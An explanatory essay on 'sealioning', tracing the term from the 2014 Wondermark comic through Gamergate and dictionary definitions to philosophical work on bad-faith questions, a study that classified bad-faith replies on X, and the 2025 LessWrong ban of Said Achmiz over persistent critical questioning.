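# Sealioning: bad-faith demands for evidence and the charge against rationalist debate style

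## What is sealioning, and where did the word come from?

Sealioning is the practice of persistently but politely pressing someone for evidence or debate that the person does not want. People who use the word usually mean that the asker is also acting in bad faith, hiding their real aim behind questions whose answers they may not care about. The word comes from a September 2014 webcomic and spread during Gamergate, an online fight over video games and the gaming press. Critics have since made this accusation against communities that value asking for evidence, including LessWrong, a forum whose members try to improve their reasoning.

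The word "sealioning" covers two separate complaints. The first is that the asker is insincere and only pretends to want an answer. The second is that the asker, who may badly want an answer, feels entitled to a stranger's time. An honest questioner is innocent of the first, however long the questions go on, but can still be guilty of the second.

Several related terms often come up in discussions of sealioning. "Just asking questions" means phrasing a doubtful claim as a question to avoid having to defend it. A Gish gallop overwhelms an opponent with more arguments than anyone could answer in the time available. The burden of proof is the duty to support a claim, which usually falls on the person who makes it. Because of that convention, a request for evidence looks legitimate, and a refusal can look like an admission that there is no evidence.

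### The strip

David Malki published "The Terrible Sea Lion" as strip no. 1062 of his webcomic Wondermark on September 19, 2014. *Sea-Lioning*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, reproduces the strip. It opens with a finely dressed couple out in public, where the woman says she doesn't mind most marine mammals but could do without sea lions. Her companion warns her not to say that out loud, but a sea lion appears and explains that it couldn't help overhearing.

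The sea lion asks for a civil conversation about her statement and for evidence of anything bad that a sea lion has ever done to her. When she objects, it tells her there is no need to raise her voice. It later follows the couple home and into their bedroom. They tell it to leave their house, and it replies that it is just curious whether she has any sources. It says that she made her statement in public, and asks whether she is unable to defend it or unwilling to have a reasoned discussion. It adds that it has been "unfailingly polite" and that the two of them have been nothing but rude. In the last panel, the sea lion says "We shall resume in an hour" as the couple try to eat breakfast.

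### From a comic to a verb

The strip appeared during Gamergate. Jhaver, Chan and Bruckman (2018) recount in *The View from the Other Side* that the movement emerged in August 2014 from a controversy around the game developer Zoe Quinn, who was harassed as a result. Its supporters said they cared about ethics in games journalism, and soon also about censorship and political correctness. Opponents received death and rape threats and had their private details published. Many supporters disowned such tactics and said they had been targets too.

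Within two days, readers were using "sea lion" as a verb. Word Spy's *sea lion*, an entry in a dictionary of new words, quotes a tweet of September 21, 2014, in which Laralyn McWilliams described the response when she shared someone else's post. One person answered her, and "Everyone else sea-lioned in." Word Spy also found a tweet from a few hours earlier that used the verb about Gamergate. The verb was therefore in use more than two weeks before the Reddit post that often appears in histories of the word. In that post, on October 9, a user of GamerGhazi, a forum opposed to Gamergate, shared the strip under the title "New term for GG behaviour – Sealioning?"

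On October 11 the strip reached a larger audience through Slate's *Twitter Is Broken* (2014), which read it as satire of the way Gamergate supporters politely joined, uninvited, Twitter conversations that criticized them. Even some supporters conceded that Malki had a point, and a few began calling themselves sea lions. The article did not use the verb, and it put much of the blame on Twitter's design, which let anyone overhear any conversation. If a dozen people independently disagreed with someone at once, that person could become defensive or even frightened, however polite the critics were. This could happen even if every critic sincerely wanted an answer. Slate also quoted the essayist Arthur Chu, who likewise objected to the intrusion, complaining that Gamergate supporters barraged people with questions about things that were none of their business.

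On October 23, Malki published a post titled "'Sea Lion' Has Been Verbed" (Wondermark, 2014), collecting tweets that show people already using the word in different ways. Feminist Frequency, a feminist media-criticism project, welcomed it as vocabulary for "the less obvious harassment tactics used against women online." Ferrett Steinmetz had sent the strip to a man who kept commenting after Steinmetz said he didn't want to argue that day. The man replied that it didn't apply to him. Another user thought it was mad to expect to say something in public without being challenged.

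Over the next few weeks, writers put more emphasis on bad faith. On November 20 a game critic writing as Tegiminis published "Why Sealioning Is Bad." The linguist Arnold Zwicky later summarized its argument in a blog post, *Disruptive conversation*, saying that the demands for evidence aim to disrupt a conversation rather than advance it. In December Katie Notopoulos of BuzzFeed, quoted by Word Spy, described a fuller strategy in which the sea lion annoys its target into an outburst and then poses as the victim. Gamergate supporters made a joke of the name by opening a donation page for sea lion conservation with the wildlife charity WWF on November 25. According to Know Your Meme, the page had reached its $5,000 goal by November 27.

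### What the dictionaries made of it

Daniel Chandler and Rod Munday included "sealioning" in their Oxford Dictionary of Social Media in 2016. They treat it as a put-down for people who confrontationally burst into an online discussion and relentlessly demand answers and evidence. They don't specify a motive.

Later dictionary accounts describe sealioning as insincere. In 2020 Merriam-Webster added the word to "Words We're Watching," its series on words that are increasingly used but have not yet met its criteria for entry. Merriam-Webster's *What is 'Sealioning'?* calls the behavior "disingenuous" and says that the questions may seem like an effort to learn but are meant to wear down the other person's goodwill until they lash out and look unreasonable. Dictionary.com's *sealioning*, a slang entry that its editors describe as an informal summary rather than a formal definition, likewise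 contrasts an impression of sincere curiosity with a "real goal" of irritating the target. Philosophers have since tried to define bad-faith questions more exactly.

In March 2026 the linguist Mark Liberman noted in Language Log's *TIL* (2026) that Wiktionary had an entry for sealioning but Merriam-Webster and the Oxford English Dictionary did not. There is no clear sign that either has added it since. Oxford University Press' *What's new in the Oxford English Dictionary?* (2026) highlights humblebrag and life hack among the more than 900 words, phrases and senses in the June update, but does not mention sealioning. Merriam-Webster's 2026 announcement of 1,400 new words and definitions does not mention it either. Both announcements name only a small share of the additions, though, so the word may have been added without being mentioned.

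### The case for the sea lion

Readers were arguing about the strip before most of them had heard the verb. By October 3, 2014, Malki was tweeting that some people called the woman a "sea lion racist" and thought she deserved to be confronted. When Liberman posted the strip on Language Log in 2026, several commenters still took the sea lion's side. One observed that the comic doesn't quite show what "sealioning" came to mean, because the sea lion has just heard a bigoted remark about its own kind, while the troll in dictionary definitions has no real grievance and is looking for trouble. Another, Kenny Easwaran, recalled that he had found the sea lion sympathetic in 2014 too, at least if one overlooks that it keeps turning up in the couple's private rooms. The lexicographer Jonathan Lighter called the cartoon ambiguous in a 2022 thread titled *sealioning* on the American Dialect Society's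 mailing list.

Malki answered in January 2015 in Wondermark's *2014 Errata*, a mock list of the past year's mistakes. He allowed that the reading was valid if one took the comic "as written," but said the sea lion stood for people who behave in a certain way. He had drawn an animal to avoid associating the behavior with any human group. He argued that because people choose how to behave, objecting to their behavior is unlike prejudice based on race or species.

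On that reading, the sea lion gives the woman her evidence by following her home. A reader who has seen only the first panel cannot know this, and the journalist Jesse Singal bases the fullest defense of the sea lion on that fact. In *Of Course The Sea Lion Is Right*, Singal takes "I could do without sea lions" as a wish that a whole species did not exist. He argues that anyone who overhears such a thing about his own kind has a right to challenge it, especially if he does so politely. He also argues that Malki cannot defend the strip by calling the example satire, because the choice of example changes how readers judge the sea lion. Singal imagines the same strip with a woman who dislikes the superhero film *Ant-Man* and a fan who will not let it go. In that version the fan is plainly a pest, because so little is at stake.

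Singal is right that the insult matters. It gives the sea lion a good reason to ask its first question, but a much weaker one for asking again at breakfast. Singal does not defend that part, and he accepts that people may block a questioner who becomes too aggressive. He goes too far, though, in arguing that the home invasion has no real-life counterpart because real sealioners barge into a private space "in zero percent of cases". Dictionary.com quotes a tweet of November 4, 2014, in which S.I. Rosenbaum reports blocking a man to avoid a debate, only for him to look up Rosenbaum's details and send an email to continue it.

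Singal had used the word himself in an October 2014 *New York Magazine* piece, cited by Word Spy, which asked why discussing Gamergate on Twitter brought on such an "insane level of sea-lioning." He later objected to people who state a controversial opinion in public and then dismiss anyone who politely questions it as a sea lion. He writes that they are accusing the questioner of bad faith, which is usually hard to prove because no one can know another person's motives. This is a strong objection to the dictionary sense of the word. It has less force against the complaint about entitlement, because an onlooker can see whether someone kept asking after the other person had said no.

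Malki later emphasized entitlement when he explained the strip. He told Maclean's, in *This neologism on Merriam-Webster's list of words to watch* (2021), that he had not set out to coin a phrase. He was targeting the idea that "any random patient stranger" has a claim on another person's attention for as long as the stranger likes. He did not mention lying or pretense, and nothing in the strip clearly shows them. The sea lion never reveals a hidden purpose, and all its lines are consistent with being sincerely hurt and wanting an explanation. Dictionary.com's summary of the comic says that the sea lion "pretends to be nice and reasonable." That interpretation is natural for readers who had met the word during Gamergate, but the joke works even if Malki did not intend it.

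### The forum that took up the name

The people first called sealions had their own account of the label. Jhaver, Chan and Bruckman, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out to describe KotakuInAction, the main Gamergate forum on Reddit, as its members saw it. The forum had 88,496 subscribers by December 2017. In the spring of 2016 they held semi-structured interviews with 13 users, twelve men and one woman, most lasting 60 to 90 minutes. Between January and May they also spent more than 100 hours observing and taking part in the forum. They collected a random sample of 1,000 posts to find out which topics, websites and other forums the members favored, so the sample does not measure how often anyone sealioned.

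The picture at the top of the forum showed Vivian James, a character from Gamergate comics, riding a sea lion. Outsiders condemned sealioning as an intrusive way of dragging an unwilling person into a debate, but Jhaver and colleagues found that the forum's members had embraced it as a norm. Members gave sources for their own claims and expected sources from others in ordinary conversation. The researchers suggest that trolls may have encouraged the habit, since members often asked for evidence to check that a newcomer was not a troll. Members also kept a website, deepfreeze.it, where they filed evidence of what they saw as misconduct by games journalists for use in later arguments.

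Some of the interviewees complained that opponents treated sincere disagreement as harassment and blocked them for it. The evidence that members saw the word "sealioning" itself as a way to silence them comes from one man, a 26-year-old medical professional. He said that he asked for gun statistics from 1980 during a debate, was told that this was "a sealioning question", and was blocked. His account may well be true, but the study has no record of the other side of the exchange. Jhaver and colleagues also warn that their volunteers were probably among the forum's most moderate members and on their best behavior. Some were ruder on Twitter than in the interviews.

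The researchers' point about the number of messages may matter more than members' accounts of their own motives. In dogpiling, one person receives a flood of messages from many people. Much of it arrives through private channels, so a sender may not know that hundreds of others have written much the same thing. Jhaver and colleagues conclude that it may be unreasonable to call every sender a harasser, even though harassment has taken place. A polite request for a source can be part of such a flood, and it tries the recipient's patience just as much whether or not the sender wanted to know the answer. Members of KotakuInAction customarily asked one another for sources, but on Twitter they met people who had never adopted that custom. The researchers expect conflict over appropriate speech to be especially likely on sites like Twitter, where it is unclear whose norms apply.

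## How can sealioning be told from an honest request for evidence?

One polite request for a source looks much the same whether the asker is curious or hopes to wear someone out. Any difference usually shows only after several exchanges. Amy Johnson's "The Multiple Harms of Sea Lions," a 2017 essay for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, explains how the practice works. The center's *'Sealioning' Is A Common Trolling Tactic On Social Media* (2019) quotes the essay's central passage.

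### How polite questions wear a person down

The sea lion asks questions that are basic, easy to look up, or beside the point, while loudly insisting on reasonable debate. Because this looks like a wish to learn, the target answers, and each answer brings another question. A good answer can take an hour to write, while the question may take seconds. Johnson describes two harms. The questions use up the target's "patience, attention, and communicative effort," and when the target snaps or walks away, the sea lion, who has stayed civil, can present that as proof that the target is unreasonable.

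Johnson compared sealioning to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a server with requests so it can't respond to real visitors. The damage comes from the number of requests, each of which may look ordinary. The comparison captures the exhaustion well, but it fits poorly with Johnson's claim that the questions are "intended maliciously," because a rush of real customers can also crash a server, just as dogpiling can overwhelm a person even when every message is sincere. The comparison also leaves out the harm to the target's reputation.

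### Can a friendly person harass someone by accident?

In *Just Asking! On “Friendly” Forms of Harassment* (2024), the philosopher Martha Claeys accepts most of Johnson's description but denies that sealioning has to be malicious. She starts from the legal scholar Anita Bernstein's definition of harassment as unwelcome conduct with "the purpose or effect of creating a hostile environment." Under that definition, people can harass someone without meaning to.

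Claeys argues that the questions put the target in a double bind. If she answers, she gives up time she wanted for her own work and risks making a mistake or losing her temper. If she refuses, she seems to have no evidence. Either way, the sea lion benefits by delaying her work or weakening her authority to speak.

Sealioning is hard to resist because it seems friendly. Anyone can recognize a death threat, but a person who complains about a polite question has to explain what was wrong with it. The asker can say he was only curious and wonder why that would upset her, which lets him decide what counts as hurtful. Claeys thinks having a word for the behavior helps targets point it out, but sees more promise in onlookers, who can list the answers the target has already given and say that she need not answer again.

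Her main example is a Belgian television interview from the summer of 2020. The host spent most of it asking the Belgian-Iranian actress and playwright Sachli Gholamalizad about her roots and her experience of racism, though she tried to change the subject. He repeatedly asked whether that racism was real and suggested that she had just met some bad apples. She grew visibly tired. The host was friendly throughout, seemed eager to learn, and thanked her for her insights.

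Claeys still calls this harassment. She relies on the philosopher José Medina's idea of culpable ignorance, that people can be to blame for not knowing what they could reasonably have learned. A host preparing a national broadcast should have known there was ample evidence of racism. If he had asked once, listened and moved on, Claeys would not call it harassment. She also doesn't object to an imagined feminist who writes to a game developer with sincere concerns about ethics in the industry, because answering might help them both.

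The interview is good evidence that a well-meaning person can do the same harm as a sea lion, but it is hard to apply to other cases. Gholamalizad had agreed to be interviewed, and hosts are supposed to ask questions. The complaint must therefore be that the host kept pressing one subject after she had answered and tried to move on. Calling someone's ignorance culpable also requires judging the facts, which is easy when the person doubts that racism exists. When the facts are in real dispute, each side will think the other should have known better, and people may call someone a sea lion for being wrong.

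Kelly Weirich (2023), in *On “Just Asking Questions”*, distinguishes insincerity from harm. She says a question can burden someone whatever the asker intends, as when members of a privileged group ask marginalized people to explain the history of their own oppression.

### Two askers and one definition

The most exact account of insincere questions comes from Robinson, Alfano and Astola (2025), in *Is this a bullshit question?* They build on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for statements by people who don't care whether what they say is true. A bullshit question meets four conditions:

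- It has the grammatical form of a question.
- The speaker does not care whether the answer is true or, in some cases, whether anyone answers at all.
- The speaker is using the question to do something other than ask.
- The speaker wants to hide, at least partly, what that other thing is or that it is happening.

The last condition excludes many harmless questions. Someone who says "Can you shut the door?" wants the listener to recognize the request, not to provide information.

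Robinson and colleagues treat sealioning as a kind of bullshit question that takes over a conversation, typically through repetition. Their example is "What about her emails?", which Donald Trump's supporters kept asking about Hillary Clinton during the 2016 US election. They argue that most of the people asking didn't care about the answer and wanted to shut down questions about Trump. "Just asking questions", they say, works differently, by slipping in an assumption, and one question can be enough. In their example from 2024, the White House press secretary had defended Haitian immigrants as a vulnerable community, and a reporter asked her whether there were any invulnerable ones. He could not take over the conversation, because she could move on to another reporter, and did.

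Two men might each ask the same woman for evidence ten times in an evening. One only wants to keep her busy. He pretends to be curious but doesn't care what she says, so he meets all four conditions. The other badly wants to know. He reads every answer and changes his mind when she makes a good point, but he won't leave when she tells him to. He meets only the first condition, because he cares about the truth, is really asking, and has nothing to hide. According to Robinson and colleagues, perhaps the surest sign that someone is not asking a bullshit question is that they are "willing to be surprised." The second man is willing to be surprised, but he still takes up the woman's evening.

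Robinson and colleagues define sealioning as insincere, but much of what they find wrong with it comes from persistence. They say it is worse than a single loaded question because the sea lion imposes his own agenda and, by asking incessantly, leaves other people less room to contribute. A sincere person who asks ten times does that too.

### An argument about a bus

Suppose Dana writes in a neighborhood group that the new schedule has made the number 12 bus worse. Tom asks whether she has any evidence. She links to the bus company's punctuality page, which shows that 71 percent of buses ran on time last month, down from 84 percent before the change. Tom asks what the company means by "on time." Dana tells him it means within five minutes, which is explained at the top of the page. Tom asks whether construction on Main Street could be causing the delays instead. Dana says it might be, but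 she doesn't know, and she is done with the subject for tonight. Tom replies that he is only trying to have a reasonable conversation, and asks whether she has any evidence that the bus has gotten worse.

Tom's first request was reasonable. His last is almost identical, and only the messages in between show what is wrong with it.

One useful test is whether the asker takes the answers into account. Tom ends by asking for what Dana gave him in her first reply. The test mostly indicates motive, since someone who wanted the figures would probably have used them. It isn't conclusive, because Tom may have skimmed the page, and Claeys's television host seems to have meant well but listened poorly.

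It also matters whether a question is relevant and hard to look up. Tom's question about the meaning of "on time" was relevant, but he could have answered it by reading the page. Asking it was careless with Dana's time, but that is weak evidence about his motives. His question about construction was the best of the four. It was relevant, the page did not answer it, and it exposed a gap in Dana's claim that the schedule was to blame. Anyone who called him a sea lion at that point would have dismissed a good objection.

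Tom never says what would satisfy him. Claeys quotes Emily Sullivan and colleagues, who take good faith to mean, roughly, being willing to change one's views given some conceivable evidence. Dana can check for this by asking Tom what would convince him. He might say he would accept figures for another route that passes the same construction, which would give the discussion a natural end. If he can't name anything, that suggests he isn't looking for an answer.

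Another sign of Tom's motive is whether he holds himself to the same standard. If he told the group last week, without giving a source, that everyone preferred the new schedule, that would be only weak evidence of bad faith, since people often demand more proof from opponents without noticing.

The remaining test is whether Tom accepts a refusal. He carried on after Dana said she was done, and anyone can see that without guessing what he was thinking.

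Suppose instead that Tom accepts the figures, says that data for the number 15 would settle the question about construction, and withdraws his own unsupported claim. He then asks Dana again at breakfast, and once more by private message. He now passes every test of motive but fails the test of refusal. Dictionary definitions that require pretense don't cover him, but he is the patient, entitled stranger that Malki said he was criticizing. A troll who asks one insincere question and leaves when told to has worse motives but does far less harm.

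### Can researchers measure bad faith?

Chen, Leitch and colleagues (2026), in *In Bad Faith*, tried to classify replies on X, formerly Twitter, as good or bad faith. They collected 31,283 unique replies to 601 posts from 2024 with at least 100 comments each, 441 from major news outlets and 160 from US government accounts. Two people independently labeled a random sample of 400 replies, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers dropped three replies that were not in English. ChatGPT-4 then labeled the same replies using a written list of criteria.

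The two human coders agreed 87.7 percent of the time. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. ChatGPT matched the final human labels 89.0 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.75. The coders judged 68.3 percent of the replies to be in bad faith, including 78.1 percent of those from verified accounts and 62.2 percent of those from unverified ones. When ChatGPT labeled all 31,283 replies, it judged 75.1 percent to be in bad faith, including 81.3 percent of those from verified accounts. The paper's abstract gives 91.7 percent for verified accounts, which matches neither the human figure nor ChatGPT's.

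These figures don't show how common sealioning is. The criteria for bad faith include personal attacks, sarcasm, sweeping statements and changes of subject, so a reply can count as bad faith just for being rude or shallow. The criteria for good faith include a respectful tone, staying on topic, asking genuine clarifying questions, showing concern for accuracy and encouraging further interaction. A sea lion imitates nearly all of these. Tom's last message would probably count as good faith, since it is polite, on topic and asks for evidence.

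Chen and colleagues do count some sealioning behaviors, such as dismissing evidence and pretending to engage in a way that prevents real dialogue. But they judged each reply alongside only the original post, and a coder would need the whole thread to see that Tom had already received an answer or that Dana had told him to stop. The researchers suggest that platforms could consider the quality of replies when ranking them. Ranking by these labels would probably push insults down the page and leave the sea lion's replies near the top.

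### The case against a quick accusation

Even someone who reads the whole thread may get the motive wrong. Dalla Rosa and Mancini (2024), in *Sincere and Insincere Arguing*, point out that sincere and insincere arguers make the same kinds of statements and are both trying to convince the listener. A listener can therefore tell that someone is arguing without knowing what that person believes, just as a reader can tell that someone is asking for evidence without knowing whether the request is sincere.

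An accused person also has no good reply. He can say that he really wants to know, but a sealioner would say the same. If he asks what he did wrong, he has made another request for evidence. This double bind is much like the one Claeys describes, except that it traps the asker.

Robinson and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a boss asks whether anyone is available for tomorrow's opening shift. A worker asks if that is an order, and the boss says, "No, I was just asking." They conclude from the denial that it was a bullshit question all along. That conclusion is fair in their story, where the boss is bluffing, but a real boss who only wanted to know who was free would give the same answer.

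Rejecting a question can be unjust. Dennis Whitcomb's *Lysistrata's Lament* takes its title from Aristophanes' comedy, in which Lysistrata recalls that wives politely asked their husbands for news of the war, and the husbands told them to shut up because war was for men. Whitcomb calls this an interrogative injustice because the husbands resisted the questions out of a prejudice that women were bad at seeking knowledge about war. He adds in a note that such a prejudice might instead concern the asker's sincerity, with the listener assuming that the asker just wants to show off. A charge of sealioning also assumes insincerity, so it may wrong the asker in the same way if it comes from prejudice.

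Lysistrata's story also shows a limit of the refusal test. The wives went quiet when told to, but spoke up again when worse news came. By that test alone, they would look a little like sea lions, but their husbands owed them an answer because the wives had to live with their decisions about the war. Dana owes Tom much less, because her claim was about a bus and she has already supported it.

Dana can also refuse to continue without accusing Tom of anything. Joshua Habgood-Coote (2025), in *Asking a Question is a Proposal in Shared Inquiry*, rejects the view that asking a question means expressing ignorance and directing someone else to fix it. A teacher who asks for the capital of Mali already knows it. Frederick Douglass asked in 1852 what the Fourth of July meant to the American slave, and then answered the question himself. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert posed problems that nobody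 in his audience could yet solve. Habgood-Coote argues that each of them was proposing that both sides adopt a shared intention that one of them, or both together, would answer.

Habgood-Coote does not discuss declining a question, but people can normally decline a proposal. They can also decline a request, so the right to refuse doesn't depend on his theory. The theory does give a reason why refusing need not be evasive. Until both people accept, there is no shared inquiry for either to abandon. He mentions a Romanian particle, *oare*, that by one linguist's account lets a speaker ask something while leaving open whether anyone will take it up. An English speaker can do the same by adding "no need to answer."

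Dana might say, "I don't want to discuss this any more." She would be making no claim about Tom's motives, so he would have no charge to dispute. Her refusal could still be unfair if she answered men's questions but declined the same ones from women. Refusing may also weaken a person's case, because onlookers can reasonably treat a claim without evidence as unproven. This matters little for Dana, who gave her figures before she stopped.

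## Is asking for evidence on LessWrong sealioning?

LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalist community, a movement that aims to improve reasoning and has close ties to work on AI risk. The Asterisk magazine essay *rat traps* calls LessWrong the rationalists' "de facto common room." People who post there can expect readers to ask them to define a term, give an example of a supposed pattern, or provide evidence for a claim.

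LessWrong members disagree about what the site's culture is like. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, writes in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025) that when he asked people about it, he heard one of two answers more than half the time. Some said the site forces you to get your arguments together. Others said you put a lot of work into a post, and then commenters tear apart some minor point while acting superior. Habryka thinks both are right.

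### Who has called it sealioning?

Few named critics are on record accusing LessWrong of sealioning, though outsiders have criticized it for many other things. LessWrong's own page *criticisms of the rationalist movement* covers claims that the movement is a cult led by Eliezer Yudkowsky, has ties to the far-right neoreaction movement, and neglects empirical work. The Reddit forum SneerClub exists to mock rationalists. In an *r/SneerClub archives* thread on the forum's origins, members discuss its left-wing politics and the former fans of the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex who had joined.

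The clearest use of the word comes from a LessWrong discussion of circling, a structured kind of group conversation, in which a user proposed "sealioning" as a name for a pattern in the site's comments. A moderator replied that the user had probably meant well but had picked a bad term. As the moderator understood it, a sea lion tries to have a reasoned discussion without noticing whether the setting is right or whether the other person has agreed to take part, which the moderator called "buy-in." But people who dislike reasoned argument also use "sealioning" to make any request for clarification sound like oppression. The word therefore confuses ignoring someone's buy-in with caring about reasoning, so it is hard to criticize one without seeming to criticize the other.

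The moderator also argued that part of the complaint can't apply to LessWrong. The sea lion in the comic intrudes on a private conversation and follows a couple home, but LessWrong's front page is a place for public discussion.

Someone who posts an argument on a discussion forum has invited comments, so a stranger who asks once for evidence isn't intruding. But the author may not want a twentieth question from the same person. LessWrong partly allows for this by letting many authors ban individual commenters from their own posts.

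### Why did LessWrong ban Said Achmiz?

On August 22, 2025, Habryka banned Said Achmiz from LessWrong for three years. Achmiz was one of the site's most persistent critics of other people's posts. Habryka estimates that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year for seven years trying to get Achmiz to comment differently. He says he would have acted much sooner if Achmiz hadn't built useful things for the community, including GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong.

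The moderators had first warned Achmiz roughly eight years before the ban. In 2023 he clashed with Duncan Sabien, a prominent LessWrong author. According to the moderators' timeline in *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads*, Sabien published a post about a pattern of commenting, "Killing Socrates", which alluded to Achmiz without naming him. Commenters then named him and, in a thread where he couldn't reply, argued about whether he was good for the site. The moderators later limited him to three comments per post per week for three months.

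The ban announcement describes a critic who defends himself by saying he is "just asking questions," though it doesn't use the word "sealioning." Much of its argument is about the demands such a critic makes on an author's time.

Habryka argues that the critic's job is easy. A critic doesn't have to defend a position, and nobody minds if he disappears halfway through. He can take credit for drawing out a useful explanation if the author answers well, or for exposing a bad idea if the author doesn't. The author usually feels obliged to keep replying, and Habryka guesses that a reply most readers would accept takes about five times as long to write as the critical comment that prompted it. He doesn't think this matters much where people trust each other, but where they don't, he thinks one person can overwhelm almost any author with questions, however good the author's work is. Like Amy Johnson,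 he compares this to a denial-of-service attack.

### What do twenty questions cost?

Suppose a commenter spends 40 minutes writing twenty questions, at two minutes each. If each answer takes five times as long to write as its question, the author needs 200 minutes, or more than three hours, to answer them all.

The author has just as much work to do if the commenter really wants to know. If four curious readers each spend ten minutes asking five questions, none of them has done anything unreasonable, but the author still faces 200 minutes of work. The ratio of answering time to asking time therefore measures the burden on the author, but we can't infer anyone's motive from it.

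It also doesn't show that answering takes too much time. If the answers save 400 readers a minute of confusion each, the author's 200 minutes were worthwhile. The author could also answer the three best questions in half an hour and skip the rest, if skipping them did no harm.

Five to one is also only a guess, and the true ratio must vary widely. Writing "Examples?" takes perhaps ten seconds. Answering might take an author two minutes with examples at hand (12 to one), or an hour if they have to look for some (360 to one).

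Habryka had compared LessWrong to a mathematics seminar, where people who keep asking easily answered questions lose standing and are eventually told to interrupt less. In his reply to the ban, Achmiz invited readers to look up every comment in which he had asked for examples and count how often anyone had readily supplied them. If people seldom had, he said, his questions were not easily answered and the comparison failed.

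He didn't supply the count. A low count would be a good defense against the charge that his questions were trivial, since a claim nobody can illustrate probably deserves a challenge. It would not show that his questions took little time to answer, because the hardest questions take the most time.

### Was the standard applied to everyone?

Habryka points to a related essay, "Beware Isolated Demands for Rigor," by Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex. People make an isolated demand for rigor when they hold one claim to a strict standard that they don't apply to others. Suppose a man won't believe that meditation improves concentration without several large randomized trials, but believes that coffee does because a friend said so. He can reasonably ask for trials, but he is being unfair if he asks for them only when he dislikes the claim.

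Making an isolated demand for rigor is different from demanding too much effort. Someone who demanded trials for coffee too would be consistent, but answering him would take even more effort. To show that a demand is isolated, someone has to compare it with what the asker accepts elsewhere, and the ban announcement includes no such comparison for Achmiz. It quotes another author, Benjamin Hoffman, who complained that Achmiz's demands for rigor had no sense of proportion, which sounds more like asking too much of everyone.

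Zack M. Davis, a longtime LessWrong author and a friend of Achmiz's, offers some evidence that Achmiz accepts the treatment he gives others. In *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, an 18,000-word reply published on May 30, 2026, Davis recalls a discussion of the musical *Hamilton* in which he quoted two of Achmiz's apparently contradictory remarks back to him, adding only "Hmm …" Achmiz calmly explained what he had meant. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single exchange between friends.

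### Curiosity or rebuke?

Achmiz had made a similar comment in 2018, on a post in which Hoffman used yeast to illustrate a way of explaining things. Achmiz put two quotations from the post side by side and added "Hm." Habryka considers this an example of implying that an author has done something wrong without saying so. More generally, he argues that Achmiz phrased questions so that they could be either curious or critical, then denied passing judgment when anyone objected. People in a seminar can hear a questioner's tone and remember how he behaved last week, but he may be a stranger to most of the people reading him online.

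Davis reads "Hm" as a real criticism, which Achmiz spelled out when asked. Hoffman had faulted conventional teaching for having too little to do with students' lives, but offered skills from time-travel and Robinson Crusoe stories as a better model. Achmiz thought fiction was an odd guide to practical skills. Jimmy, a commenter replying to Davis, thought the brevity was the problem because it suggested the mistake was too obvious to explain. He proposed asking "Doesn't this fall apart as soon as we notice you're talking about fiction?" and adding "What am I missing?"

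Jimmy's version would have taken Achmiz perhaps fifteen seconds and saved Hoffman from guessing. Still, the thread is a poor example of a critic who does no work. Habryka says that Achmiz refused to do much cognitive labor in the rest of the thread, but Achmiz counts more than a dozen further comments there, almost 6,000 words, explaining his reasoning. Davis found that Habryka had called one of them, about 750 words long, "a great comment."

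Davis also defends asking an ambiguous question. When an author mentioned having heard of some awful real-world cases, Achmiz asked for a few, saying they would be instructive to examine. Davis grants that Achmiz may have suspected a bluff, but thinks saying so would have been worse, because the author might really have had examples. This argument works well for a first question, which gives an honest author an easy way to answer. It is less convincing after several rounds, when a critic who has decided that the author is wrong could say so and explain why.

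Raymond Arnold, one of the moderators, had made a similar distinction in 2023. In comments reproduced in the ban announcement, he said that Achmiz's first couple of comments on a post tended to be worthwhile, but he objected to the long discussion that could follow.

### Does the effort ratio matter?

Davis accepts that asking is usually easier than answering, but calls the ratio of effort "logically irrelevant." Checking an idea generally takes less work than producing one, so anyone who tries to understand a difficult post will have questions that take longer to answer than to ask. An author who cares about the truth should be glad when a question exposes a flaw, so a determined critic is helping the author. Readers can vote down a stupid question, and the author can ignore it.

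This is a good reason not to treat the ratio as evidence of an attack. A reviewer who spends an hour finding a flaw in a year's work has done the author a favor. But the value of questions depends on their quality. Twenty questions may be worth 200 minutes of the author's time if they expose three flaws, but probably not if they rest on misreadings. The author often has to think about the questions to tell which kind they are.

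Davis relies on readers to sort them out. He says that probing questions rarely get high scores on LessWrong and that thorough answers often do. Habryka trusts the votes less because he thinks most people stop voting a few replies into a thread, leaving the moderators and a handful of very active users to decide the scores. An author may then mistake the view of those few for that of the whole site. Habryka admits that he doesn't look at individual votes and isn't sure this is what happens. Davis gives no figures for his claim either. Someone could test both claims by comparing who votes on a thread's first comment with who votes on its fifth.

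### What does silence prove?

Ignoring a question can hurt an author if readers hold the silence against them. Habryka says readers do, and that Achmiz encouraged them to. He quotes a 2020 comment in which Achmiz wrote that authors always have an obligation to respond to simple requests for definitions or examples. If nobody responds, Achmiz wrote, "the author should be interpreted as ignorant."

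Achmiz clarified the same day that the author didn't have to reply to any particular comment. Someone else could answer, or the author could address the question in later work. Davis faults the ban announcement for only linking to this clarification in a footnote. In 2023 Achmiz wrote that people who found a comment of his useless should "by all means downvote and ignore" it. He later told Davis that authors are obliged to answer criticism in the same sense that they are obliged not to misrepresent their opponents, and that readers will think less of those who habitually fail to do it.

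These statements are consistent if Achmiz thought that a simple request for an example almost always had some use. They make him sound much less like someone who believes strangers owe him their time. But under them, an author who doesn't respond to such a request still looks as though they had no answer.

Davis argues that no rule can change this, because silence is some evidence that an author has no answer. He is right, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often authors reply when they have one. Suppose readers initially think there is a 50 percent chance that the author has an answer, and that authors without one always stay silent. If authors who have an answer reply 90 percent of the time, silence raises the chance that this author has none from 50 to about 91 percent. If they are so busy that they reply only 20 percent of the time, silence raises it to only about 56 percent.

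The more questions an author faces, the less each unanswered one should count against them. But a reader who opens a single thread sees one polite question with no reply, and may not know about the others. Habryka says this is why it didn't help much when the moderators told Achmiz that authors had no general duty to reply, since most readers never saw them say it.

### Could authors have banned him themselves?

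Davis thinks a much smaller remedy was already available. Since 2018, authors with 50 karma (points earned from votes) had been able to ban people from their personal blog posts, and those with 2,000 could also ban them from front-page posts. Eight users had banned Achmiz, so they no longer had to read his comments under their posts, while everyone who valued his criticism could still get it.

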